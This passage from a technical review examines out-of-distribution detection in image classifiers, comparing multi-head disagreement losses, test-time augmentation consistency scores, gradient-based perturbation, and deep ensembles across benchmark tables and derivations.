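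On handwritten digits, the penalised heads had twice the variance of a deep ensemble (0.90 × 10⁻³ against 0.44 × 10⁻³), but their AUROC was slightly lower than the ensemble's on both OOD sets. On the small CIFAR-10 network, their calibration error was 0.090, compared with 0.135 for orthogonal heads. A method can therefore provide some benefits of an ensemble without detecting OOD inputs as well.

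Detection also depends on the weight of the penalty. On the ResNet-18, it was best at a weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 4, the heads were more diverse, but AUROC fell to 0.765 on near-OOD data and 0.833 on far-OOD data. Gillis and Spadon chose 0.5 after an experiment on digits, and the same value was also best on CIFAR-10. Both experiments measured OOD detection, so OOD data informed the most important setting of the training loss, even though the loss itself used no outliers.

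### A hundred heads can be worse than five

The variance-gated ensembles of Gillis and colleagues treat disagreement between heads as a reason to trust a class less. For each class, let $\bar p$ be the average probability and $s$ the standard deviation across heads. A layer multiplies every head's probability for that class by

$$\Gamma = 1 - e^{-\bar p/(ks)}$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. The network learns $k$ for each class during training. A class with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps nearly all its weight when $k=1$, while a standard deviation of 0.4 cuts the factor to 0.78.

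The gating layer does not counteract collapse and, if anything, reduces diversity. The average variance of five heads on house numbers fell from 0.00097 to 0.00081 when the layer was added. For five separate networks trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by about half.

The framework also has its own OOD score. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the two highest average probabilities, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the score is

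$$1 - \bar p_1\left(1 - e^{-(\bar p_1-\bar p_2)/(s_1+s_2)}\right)$$

When the heads agree closely and one class is clearly ahead, the score is almost exactly one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the heads' average prediction. Disagreement between the heads raises the score. For two classes with average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.10 if both standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.34 if both are 0.3. The score is therefore a confidence measure with a correction for spread, so a good result with it does not show that spread alone can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

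Gillis and colleagues trained last-layer ensembles on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. With 5 heads, their score reached an AUROC of 0.941 and an FPR@95 of 17%. FPR@95 rose to 24% with 10 heads, and AUROC fell to about 0.92 with 100. Pairwise KL divergence did worse, with an AUROC of 0.891 at 100 heads. The gating layer did not help here, since pairwise KL reached only 0.875 with it.

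Their supplement traces the decline to ID inputs. It marks out a fixed band of pairwise KL values and counts the inputs inside it:

| Heads | ID inputs in the band | OOD inputs in the band | OOD share divided by ID share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 17.9% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 32.5% | 10.8 |
| 100 | 9.0% | 52.2% | 5.8 |

The supplement gives the ratio for five heads as 10.9, probably because it was calculated from unrounded shares. Either way, the separation within the band hardly changes between 5 and 10 heads and then falls by almost half. These figures illustrate the decline but do not measure it well. The band runs from the 90th to the 99th percentile of ID inputs at 100 heads, so it contains 9.0% of them by construction. The fall in AUROC does not depend on how the band is chosen.

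Adding heads should not by itself raise pairwise KL. The measure is an average over pairs of different heads, so if the heads were interchangeable samples, adding more would only make the average more precise. But the variance between heads also more than tripled, from 0.97 to 3.2 thousandths, so heads trained in a group of 100 must differ more from one another than heads trained in a group of 5. One possible reason is that each head's errors affect the loss less when the loss depends on the average of 100 predictions, as it does with the gating layer. That would create disagreement on all inputs, including familiar images.

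Two other experiments also suggest that the number of heads matters less than whether training them together changes each one. Gillis and Spadon trained between 4 and 128 ordinary heads on frozen digit features, and the AUROC on unseen digits stayed between 0.923 and 0.926. When the network is frozen and no penalty links the heads, adding heads need not change the existing ones. Gillis and colleagues also combined heads with dropout. Increasing the number of predictions from 5 to 100 barely changed the variance and raised the AUROC of pairwise Jensen-Shannon divergence only from 0.911 to 0.916.

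### Disagreement on blurred images

Anumasa and colleagues trained heads to give different predictions on altered copies of the training images. They used spiking networks, whose units send brief on-or-off pulses over several time steps. Such networks can save energy on specialised hardware, for example on a satellite. They trained two of these networks on EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-cover classes, then froze each network and replaced its output layer with five small two-layer heads.

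During head training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels only on the clean images. On the blurred images they receive no labels, and the loss rewards them for disagreeing:

$$\text{cross-entropy on clean images} \;-\; 0.3 \times \text{MI on blurred images}$$

They call the right-hand quantity the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals MI when the heads are equally weighted. MI between five heads cannot exceed $\log 5$, so the reward for disagreement is limited.

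They chose blur after testing five separately trained networks on altered EuroSAT images. The networks' average MI was 0.02 on clean images, 0.03 after a 90-degree rotation, 0.25 with added noise and 0.29 with strong blur. Real ensembles therefore disagree on strongly blurred images, which still show the coarse layout of the scene. The heads learn to imitate this one aspect of an ensemble's behaviour without seeing the ensemble's predictions.

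The OOD inputs came from two collections of aerial photographs, UCM and AID. Each cell gives AUROC followed by FPR@95. Every method except the deep ensemble uses one shared network. The two network types are Spikformer (a spiking transformer) and a spiking version of ResNet-19.

| Method and score | Spikformer, UCM | Spikformer, AID | ResNet-19, UCM | ResNet-19, AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, MSP | 0.895 / 44% | 0.906 / 43% | 0.890 / 44% | 0.900 / 43% |
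| MC dropout in the head, MSP | 0.921 / 34% | 0.937 / 31% | 0.889 / 43% | 0.903 / 40% |
| Five disagreeing heads, MSP | 0.948 / 23% | 0.953 / 23% | 0.899 / 39% | 0.910 / 39% |
| Five disagreeing heads, MI | 0.947 / 22% | 0.949 / 22% | 0.908 / 38% | 0.904 / 41% |
| Deep ensemble of five, MSP | 0.948 / 24% | 0.954 / 23% | 0.918 / 34% | 0.928 / 32% |

On Spikformer, one network with five heads matched five separate networks with only 4% more parameters. On ResNet-19, it closed about a third of the gap in AUROC. Some of the success on Spikformer may come from features that already separate these datasets. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, reached 0.951 on UCM with no extra heads. On ResNet-19 the same distance reached 0.834, so the extra heads did help there.

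To isolate the effect of the disagreement loss, Anumasa and colleagues compared heads trained with it to heads trained only on cross-entropy. They report this comparison for three separately trained networks with five heads each, which is an ensemble rather than a single network. On UCM, the disagreement loss raised the AUROC of MI from 0.933 to 0.960 for Spikformer and from 0.913 to 0.927 for ResNet-19. They write that nothing else differed between the two methods, but their supplement says that the ordinary heads each received separately shuffled batches, while the disagreeing heads shared batches. The disagreeing heads also train on 30% fewer labelled images per pass. Neither difference obviously favours the disagreement loss.

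Measuring the disagreement directly brought little extra benefit. With one shared network, the entropy of the averaged prediction beat MI in three of the four tests. Training for disagreement can also improve detection with entropy and MSP, because heads that choose different classes have a flatter average. It can therefore help even when a score that measures only spread is not the best one.

The tests of the settings are too noisy to rank them. On ResNet-19 with a disagreement weight of 0.1, the FPR@95 on UCM was:

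| Number of heads | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR@95 | 39.3 ± 4.3% | 39.6 ± 3.0% | 38.5 ± 4.6% | 37.9 ± 3.7% | 37.2 ± 4.8% | 38.0 ± 4.8% |

The averages differ by at most 2.4 points, while the standard deviations over three trained networks range from 3.0 to 4.8. The full search covered weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chosen setting, five heads with a weight of 0.3, came within about 1.2 points of the best. Anumasa and colleagues reasonably conclude that the method is not sensitive to these settings. The figures are also not good evidence that seven heads are better than two. Because every column uses the same three networks, differences calculated network by network might be more precise, but the table does not include them.

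In the main results, the scores for three networks are averages over the ten ways to choose three out of five. Any two of these choices share at least one network, so the standard deviations are smaller than those of fully retrained systems. The deep ensemble of five has a standard deviation of exactly 0 because there is only one way to choose all five. With ResNet-19 on UCM, the reported advantage of three networks with disagreeing heads over that ensemble is 0.003 AUROC, which is too small to rely on.

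### Methods grouped by the data they need

Disagreement is easiest to train on OOD inputs themselves. Yu and Aizawa did this in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019), using two heads on one shared network. They first trained both heads on labelled ID data. They then added an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs and trained the heads to differ on it while still classifying the labelled data correctly.

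The loss for the unlabelled data increases the difference between the two heads' entropies until the average difference reaches a set margin, so one head becomes uncertain and the other confident. At test time, the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two predictions, which suits the disagreement that the training creates. If one head predicts (0.5, 0.5) and the other (0.99, 0.01), that sum is 0.98 out of a possible 2, while MI is only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1.

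Tifrea, Stavarache and Yang use the same kind of unlabelled mixture in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection Using Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement* (2022), but they train several networks. Each network trains on the correctly labelled ID data and the whole unlabelled set. They give every image in the unlabelled set the same arbitrary label, and use a different label for each network, such as "cat" for one and "truck" for another.

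The method depends on stopping training early. An unlabelled photograph of a dog resembles many training photographs labelled "dog", and these outweigh the false label at first. No labelled training photographs resemble an unlabelled airplane, so each network soon learns its own arbitrary label for it. If training stops at the right moment, the networks disagree about the airplane but agree about the dog. With too much training, they would memorise the false label for both. Tifrea and colleagues prove for a simple data distribution that early stopping can confine disagreement to OOD inputs.

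Both methods need a sample of the unusual inputs before training, even if it is unlabelled, so they do not suit a detector with no outlier data. This requirement can be realistic for a hospital that has collected a batch of scans and suspects that some show a new disease, but the methods do not help with the first unusual scan to arrive.

Pagliardini and colleagues use auxiliary OOD data for another purpose in *Agree to Disagree* (2023), where the aim is to find models that rely on different cues. Their disagreement loss for two predictions is

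$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the models give to the same class. The loss is 1.71 if both are 0.9 and 0.20 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.1.

Scalable Ensemble Diversification, the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, applies this kind of loss to ordinary training images. It weights each image more heavily the larger the ensemble's current classification error on it, which pushes the members to disagree mainly on hard images, such as those with an unusual view, two objects or a wrong label. The usual classification loss still applies, so on a hard image it pushes every member towards the given label while the disagreement loss pushes their predictions apart.

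Comparing every pair of members takes much more computation as the ensemble grows, so Rubinstein and colleagues apply the disagreement loss to a random subset of members at each step. They also share a frozen body between members and train only the last two layers of each. These changes allowed them to work with ImageNet. They report that their Predictive Diversity Score, computed from the diversified ensemble, detected OOD inputs better than many established detectors.

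An ensemble whose members share layers still needs more computation than a single network. In a network with 24 equally demanding layers, five members that share the first 22 need 32 layer evaluations instead of 24, an increase of a third. Fifty members would need 122, about five times as many as one network. The method also requires training and storing every member's final layers. It needs no outlier data, but it is still a jointly trained ensemble with a shared body.

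| Method | Where training encourages disagreement | Needs OOD data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Classifier Discrepancy | Unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs | Yes |
| Regularized disagreement | Unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs | Yes |
| Agree to Disagree | Auxiliary OOD inputs | Yes |
| Disagreement loss for spiking networks | Blurred ID images | No |
| Scalable Ensemble Diversification | Hard ID images | No |
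| Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles | All ID images | No |
| Variance-Gated Ensembles | Nowhere | No |

### Whether forced disagreement should carry over

Methods that use only ID data assume heads that disagree on selected training images will also disagree on OOD inputs. This is plausible. Suppose both shape and texture identify the class in most training images, but texture is easier to learn. Ordinary heads will all rely on texture. The two cues conflict in hard images, where a disagreement loss can lead one head to use shape while another keeps using texture. These heads would then disagree on an unfamiliar object with a cat's shape and a truck's texture, but not on one with both the shape and texture of a cat.

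Linear heads on frozen features make the condition precise. Let $\delta$ again be the difference between two heads' weights, so that their outputs for an input differ by $\delta^\top\varphi(x)$. Training makes this large for hard examples, with typical features $\varphi_h$, and small for easy ones, with typical features $\varphi_e$. If we write the features of an OOD input as $a\varphi_h + b\varphi_e + r$, where $r$ is the part that resembles neither, the difference is

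$$a\,\delta^\top\varphi_h + b\,\delta^\top\varphi_e + \delta^\top r$$

The forced disagreement carries over to an OOD input through $a$, the extent to which the input resembles the hard examples. If the input resembles the easy examples, $b$ dominates and the heads agree. If it resembles nothing in the training data, the result depends on $\delta^\top r$, which the disagreement loss does not control. Adding layers to the heads would complicate the formula without providing any general guarantee.

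This helps explain why blur could work for satellite images. Aerial photographs differ from EuroSAT in sensor and resolution, so they may share features with blurred images even though they are not blurred. The same heads might do less well on a new kind of land cover photographed by the same satellite. Anumasa and colleagues tested a similar case with images from the same satellite programme, in classes that either overlap with EuroSAT's or do not. With three ResNet-19 networks, the disagreement loss slightly improved the AUROC of MI on both groups, but FPR@95 worsened from 36% to 39% on the overlapping classes. Images in that group can show a familiar kind of land, so it is also doubtful that a detector should flag them.

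Forcing disagreement on ID data can also cause false alarms. The handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is a hard ID example. If every head splits its prediction evenly between the two, MI is low. A loss that rewards disagreement can turn these predictions into confident, opposed ones, which raises MI and causes the digit to be wrongly flagged as OOD.

Blur creates a similar problem, because heads trained to disagree about a blurred forest will flag the image as out-of-distribution even though it still shows a forest. The extra heads did not affect accuracy on clean EuroSAT images (97.6% for one Spikformer with or without them), but Anumasa and colleagues do not report accuracy on blurred images. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on corrupted images.

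Gillis and Spadon propose that whether diversity helps depends on the quality of the shared features. Their penalty improved detection on networks with about 94% or 95% accuracy and reduced it on the small network with 81%. The explanation fits the formula, because poor features capture little that is distinctive about OOD inputs, which leaves the heads little to disagree about. But the networks also differed in architecture, number of classes and number of heads, so the comparison does not isolate feature quality. A cleaner test would be to save one network at several stages of training, fit the same heads to each version, and compare the change in detection with the change in accuracy.

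## Perturbing the input

The easiest way to get several predictions is to alter the input. The classifier processes the original image and a few slightly changed copies, such as a brighter one and one rotated by two degrees, and the detector measures how much the predictions differ. This is called test-time augmentation, after data augmentation, the common practice of altering images during training. It works with any trained classifier, because it doesn't require training extra heads or accessing the network's internals to sample weights. Each extra prediction takes one forward pass.

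*Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) explains the idea by treating a photograph as one of many that someone could have taken of the same scene, from different angles or in different light. A classifier that recognises the scene should give the same answer for all of them. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) had already used changes in a classifier's output under natural transformations to look for wrong predictions, images from new domains and images of new classes.

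Spread under perturbation has a different source from disagreement between networks. It arises when a single network's output changes sharply in response to small changes in the image. The output can change sharply near a familiar image that lies between two classes and barely change near an unfamiliar one, so this spread is not a reliable sign that an image is unfamiliar.

### The Decision Consistency Framework

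Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ask whether this spread contains anything that the original softmax output lacks. Their main target is wrong predictions on ordinary test images, not membership of the training distribution, although they also test OOD inputs. Their Decision Consistency Framework alters each image in six ways:

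- rotation by 2 degrees
- 10% more brightness
- 10% more contrast
- faint Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1
- a slight blur
- JPEG compression at quality 75

Let $\hat y$ be the label for the original image and $c$ its top probability, and let $\hat y_k$ and $c_k$ be the same quantities for copy $k$. Label stability (LS) is the share of copies that keep the label, and confidence deviation (CD) is the average change in the top probability:

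$$\text{LS} = \frac{1}{6}\#\{k : \hat y_k = \hat y\}, \qquad \text{CD} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}|c - c_k|$$

The consistency score (CS) is the average of LS and $1 - \text{CD}$, so a high value marks a prediction as trustworthy. Suppose the original top probability is 0.90. Five copies keep the label, with top probabilities of 0.88, 0.92, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70, and the JPEG copy gets a different label with probability 0.60. LS is then 0.83, CD is 0.10 and CS is 0.87.

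CD can miss a change of label because it compares top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. If the JPEG copy had received its new label with probability 0.90, it would have added nothing to CD. CS can also be high for a network that has learned little. One output layer trained for 50 steps had an average confidence of 0.255 and a CS of 0.945, because nearly flat predictions have little room to change. The upper bound on mutual information similarly limits an ensemble with flat predictions.

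The six alterations differ greatly in their effects, and the size of the pixel change predicts those effects poorly. On CIFAR-10, brightening changed pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did, but it changed only 2.8% of the labels given by four standard convolutional networks, compared with 21.7% for JPEG. The rotation was too small to change any image in a set of 28×28-pixel retinal scans.

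### The condition for a label to flip

The framework's central result limits when an alteration can change the label. Let $z$ be the logits of the original image and the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits. An alteration changes the logits from $z$ to $z + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the logit displacement.

If the label flips, some other class $j$ now has a logit at least as large as that of the original label:

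$$z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_{\hat y} + \Delta_{\hat y}$$

Rearranging gives

$$z_{\hat y} - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y}$$

The left side is at least $\gamma$, because no other class started closer to $\hat y$ than the runner-up did. The right side is at most $|\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat y}|$. For any two numbers, $(a+b)^2 = 2(a^2+b^2) - (a-b)^2$, so $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. Since $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_{\hat y}$ are two different entries of $\Delta$, the root of their summed squares cannot exceed the length of the whole vector. A flip therefore requires

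$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

An image with logits (4, 2, 1) has a margin of 2 and a top probability of 0.84. A displacement of the logits shorter than $2/\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ cannot flip the label. The displacement (−1, 1, 0) has exactly this length and produces a tie at (3, 3, 1), so the constant $\sqrt 2$ cannot be improved. Longer displacements do not always flip the label. For example, adding 2 to every logit is a displacement of length 3.46 but changes none of the probabilities.

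The inequality holds for every image and every classifier, and can replace the altered copies for some purposes. Kalita and Singh compute $\sqrt2$ times the largest displacement for each of 1,000 unlabelled images and take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold. If new images come from the same distribution, at most 5% of them can both have a margin above the threshold and change predicted class under one of the six alterations. The highest rate of such images in 84 runs was 0.3%. The rule needs one forward pass, but it covered only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. The 5% bound also assumes that the distribution stays the same, so it does not apply to OOD inputs.

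### When stability adds information

In the inequality, a flip depends on the margin and the displacement, and only the margin can be computed from the original output. Stability can therefore provide more information about errors than the original output only if perturbing the input tends to displace wrong predictions differently from correct predictions with the same logits.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 images the logits (4, 2, 1) and mislabels 16 of them, as expected from a top probability of 0.84. If altering the images flips a quarter of the wrong predictions and a quarter of the correct ones, 4 wrong and 21 correct predictions change. Of these 25 predictions, 16% were wrong, the same as among all 100, so the flips don't help identify errors. If the alteration instead flips 8 of the 16 wrong predictions and 8 of the 84 correct ones, half of the flipped predictions were wrong,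 compared with under 10% of the rest.

To find out which case is closer to reality, Kalita and Singh divided the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they measured how well the average displacement length separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC was 0.515, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the runs. LS did slightly better at 0.535, perhaps because the margin still varies a little within each group. Adding both measures to a model that already used the margin raised AUROC by 0.003.

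The test uses only the length of the displacement, so errors could still differ from correct predictions in the direction they move. LS depends on direction, but it added little. On clean images, the alterations move correct and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and which ones flip depends mostly on the margin.

### Detecting wrong predictions

The full comparison covers 201 evaluations, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. AUROC here is the probability that a correct prediction gets a higher score than a wrong one.

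| Models | Evaluations | MSP | CS | LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks with a new output layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers with a new output layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 varied networks on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five heads | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

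CS scored lower than MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the difference was 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The scores also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Seven of the 13 varied networks also appear in the first two rows, so the evaluations are not all of different networks. Changing the weights of LS and CD did not help, and better definitions of CD raised the score for frozen convolutional networks only to 0.833.

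Averaging predictions over altered copies also improved detection. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies and taking the top probability gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary MSP. This score ignores how much the predictions differ across copies, so the gain came from averaging.

Stability did better when noise had already corrupted the images. Kalita and Singh used a standard set of CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of corruption. On the four types of noise, CS beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blur was the most useful alteration and reached an AUROC of 0.878 alone, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Two images with the same logits can then respond differently to blurring, which is when stability adds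 information.

The advantage is hard to use without knowing what kind of corruption to expect. CS was about 0.04 worse than the margin on blurred images, and slightly worse than MSP over all 19 types. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine stability with confidence. On noise, it raised AUROC over confidence alone by 0.13 when trained on labelled examples of the same noise, by 0.067 when trained on other kinds of noise, and by only 0.002 when trained on all the other families of corruption, such as blur and weather effects. In the equivalent test on blur, the model lowered AUROC by 0.046.

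### From wrong predictions to unfamiliar inputs

The flip inequality also holds for OOD images, since it does not depend on where an image comes from. An OOD image with a large margin will keep its label unless the alterations change its logits by a large amount.

Combined with the ReLU theorem of Hein and colleagues, this gives another limit on detection far from the training data. Because the network has finitely many linear regions, its logits have a maximum steepness, so a perturbation of fixed size can move them only a limited amount, while the margin keeps growing with distance. In the earlier two-class example, the margin was 0.5 times the scaling factor. If the perturbation never moves the logits by a distance of more than 3, the label cannot flip once the margin exceeds $3\sqrt 2 \approx 4.24$, which happens at a scaling factor of about 8.5. Beyond that point, the label never changes,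 even though the predictions are near-certain and meaningless. Like the theorem, this limit does not apply directly to photographs.

The AUROC of 0.515 comes from comparing correct and wrong predictions on familiar images, so it doesn't establish how well the method detects OOD inputs. OOD detection depends on whether familiar and unfamiliar images with the same margin are displaced differently. MSP's better result doesn't establish this either, because the best score for finding errors may not be the best for finding OOD inputs.

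In an experiment closer to the OOD case, Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 data used to train the output layer. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, down from 77%, but their label stability fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The network mislabelled nearly all of them and usually kept the wrong label when the image changed slightly. Classes that are entirely missing from training might also get stable labels.

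### Tests on attacked and unfamiliar images

Kalita and Singh ran a direct test on the 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary CIFAR-10 images to images of house numbers, CIFAR-100 images and attacked images, which contain small changes calculated to make the classifier make a mistake. An attack's budget is the most it may change any pixel value, and a change of 2/255 is barely visible. The table gives AUROC for separating each set from the ordinary images.

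| Score | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.366 | 0.022 | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| CS | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| CS with noise only | 0.583 | 0.061 | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| LS | 0.761 | 0.709 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Change in the last features | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

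The attack makes the network very confident in a wrong class, so MSP ranks attacked images as safer than ordinary ones. At the smaller budget, CS reached 0.83 and MSP 0.37, as Kalita and Singh had predicted. Such attacks leave the prediction sensitive to slight changes, and blurring or compressing the image can undo them. An attacker who knows about a stability check can design inputs that pass it.

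This success did not extend to the OOD images. CS was 0.049 below MSP on house numbers and 0.009 below it on CIFAR-100. LS was far worse, which means that many OOD images kept their labels under all or most of the alterations. The best score at the smaller budget was the distance that the alterations move the network's last features, but it was among the weakest on house numbers.

The exception is CS computed from the noise alteration alone. It beat MSP on house numbers by 0.02, and did so in 39 of 42 runs. Nobody had predicted this, and the same score was slightly behind MSP on CIFAR-100. It would need to work on other datasets before anyone could rely on it.

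In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) tested disagreement between altered copies at a larger scale, with four ImageNet classifiers and five OOD sets. They made two altered copies of each image, one mirrored and one with its edges cropped away, and compared three measures of the change in the predictions. Counting label changes gave an average AUROC of 0.633, the variation in entropy gave 0.724, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the original and altered predictions gave 0.787. On the same images, the energy score reached 0.818, and the margin between the top logit and the average of the next four reached 0.840.

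Label changes did badly partly because, with two copies, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Too many OOD images kept their label in both copies, so catching 95% of them required flagging every image, which made the false positive rate 100%.

The next table separates near from far OOD sets, using the average AUROC for each group.

| Classifier | Jensen-Shannon, near / far | Energy, near / far | Margin, near / far |
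|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.716 / 0.760 | 0.759 / 0.895 | 0.772 / 0.849 |
| RegNet | 0.782 / 0.869 | 0.885 / 0.957 | 0.831 / 0.911 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.744 / 0.840 | 0.624 / 0.790 | 0.767 / 0.872 |
| Swin-T | 0.712 / 0.806 | 0.732 / 0.813 | 0.780 / 0.865 |

The margin, which takes one forward pass, beat the divergence for all four classifiers on all five OOD sets. MSP was also better on average, at 0.823 compared with 0.779 for the divergence when the near and far groups count equally. Disagreement between the copies clearly beat energy on ViT-B/16, but mainly because energy did so badly there.

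A weak score can still add information that a stronger one lacks. Gursoy and Mansard tested this by putting the divergence and the energy score on a common scale and averaging them. This raised AUROC from 0.707 for energy alone to 0.765 on ViT-B/16, but lowered it from 0.830 to 0.807 on ResNet-50. Adding the divergence helped only where the energy score did poorly, and a user without OOD examples would not know whether that was true of their model.

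Their results suggest that the advantage on attacked images depends on the setting. Averaged over ten kinds of attack on the ImageNet classifiers, the divergence scored 0.612 and energy scored 0.610. Mirroring and cropping may leave more of an attack intact than blurring or compression does, but the networks and attacks also differed.

*TTA-OOD* (2024) reports that test-time augmentation improved every existing OOD score it tested on images of the digestive tract, including MSP and energy. It did not use the altered images to measure disagreement.

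### Searching for the most damaging change

Mild, fixed alterations may miss the direction in which a prediction changes most easily. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRO, a method that searches for that direction. PRO uses the gradient to find a small change to the image that lowers the model's confidence, repeats this for up to seven steps and keeps the lowest confidence it finds. It relies on the observation that confidence tends to fall further for OOD inputs than for ID ones. The final score combines the original confidence with the size of the fall, so it does not measure spread alone.

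With MSP as the confidence score, PRO lowered the average false positive rate at the 95% setting from 37% to 31% for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but AUROC rose only from 0.898 to 0.901. For CIFAR-100, the false positive rate on near OOD images rose from 55% to 56%. On ImageNet, it fell by less than one percentage point for near OOD images and rose by more than one point for far OOD images. The gains were larger with a different confidence score on a CIFAR-10 network chosen for its robustness to corrupted images, with AUROC rising from 0.921 to 0.950. Chen and colleagues chose the size and number of steps using the benchmark's validation data, so the method needs more tuning than a fixed set of alterations.

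They attribute the weaker results on larger problems to the in-distribution images. The same small change to these images barely altered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, but it had a larger effect on networks with more classes. When confidence also falls on in-distribution images, the fall no longer distinguishes them from out-of-distribution ones.

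## Comparisons across methods on image benchmarks

The cleanest way to test predictive spread is to score the same set of predictions in several ways, so that differences in the results cannot come from the networks. Xia and Bouganis did this with a deep ensemble. Most single-network methods are designed to imitate a deep ensemble, so the ensemble's results indicate how well a perfect imitation would perform.

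### Five networks trained on ImageNet classes

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks from different random seeds on ImageNet-200, which contains 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested the networks on nine OOD sets. The set closest to the training data contained other, similar ImageNet classes. The rest contained photographs of objects (Caltech-45), varied web images (OpenImage-O), plants and animals (iNaturalist), textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of colorectal cancer, random noise, and deliberately difficult images (ImageNet-O).

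The table gives averages over the nine sets. The single-network rows are also averages over the five networks.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 0.845 | 66.6% |
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Ensemble, MSP of the averaged prediction | 0.867 | 63.5% |
| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.882 | 58.0% |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
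| Ensemble, MI | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

MI had the lowest AUROC and the highest false positive rate, although it needs five networks and three of the other scores need only one. It did especially badly on iNaturalist, where its FPR@95 was 90%, compared with 59% for the entropy of one network.

Total entropy equals average entropy plus MI, so the difference between those two rows shows the effect of disagreement between ensemble members. Adding MI raised AUROC by 0.001 and FPR@95 by half a percentage point. The ensemble would therefore have kept almost all of its gain over a single network if it had averaged its members' entropies and ignored whether they chose the same class.

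The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. One network scored by energy had a slightly higher AUROC than the ensemble's total entropy, and its FPR@95 was about 10 points lower. On the near ImageNet classes, however, the energy of one network had an AUROC of only 0.760, compared with 0.779 for MI and 0.782 for the entropy of one network. Every score had an FPR@95 between 80% and 84% on that set, so none would be much use in practice.

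MI failed partly because OOD images tended to make all five networks uncertain, which left little room for the disagreement that MI measures. Xia and Bouganis compared MI on ID and OOD images with the same average entropy, which should remove this effect. On two of the three OOD sets, the distribution of MI was still almost the same as on ID images. On the third, textures, MI was slightly higher, and total entropy also detected OOD images better than average entropy did.

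MI did best on ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a trained ResNet classified with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that these images made each network overconfident, which allowed the networks' predictions to conflict, as in case B. Their hypothesis is consistent with how MI is calculated. Because the selection puts confidence scores at a disadvantage by design, we cannot infer from this result how often ordinary unfamiliar images have this effect.

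### Why ensembles still detect better

If disagreement about the class adds so little, the ensemble must have beaten its members for another reason. Xia and Bouganis propose that each network, together with its uncertainty score, is a detector with its own errors, and that averaging the scores cancels some of those errors.

Suppose one network gives two OOD inputs scores of 0.9 and 0.3 and two ID inputs scores of 0.4 and 0.1. A second network gives the same OOD inputs 0.3 and 0.9 and the same ID inputs 0.1 and 0.4. Each network scores the OOD input higher in three of the four pairs of one OOD and one ID input, so its AUROC is 0.75. The average score is 0.6 for both OOD inputs and 0.25 for both ID inputs, so the averaged scores have an AUROC of 1.

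Their formal argument rescales each score linearly into a probability that the input is OOD. If $q_m$ is the probability that detector $m$ gives to the correct answer, ID or OOD, then

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m\Big) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log q_m$$

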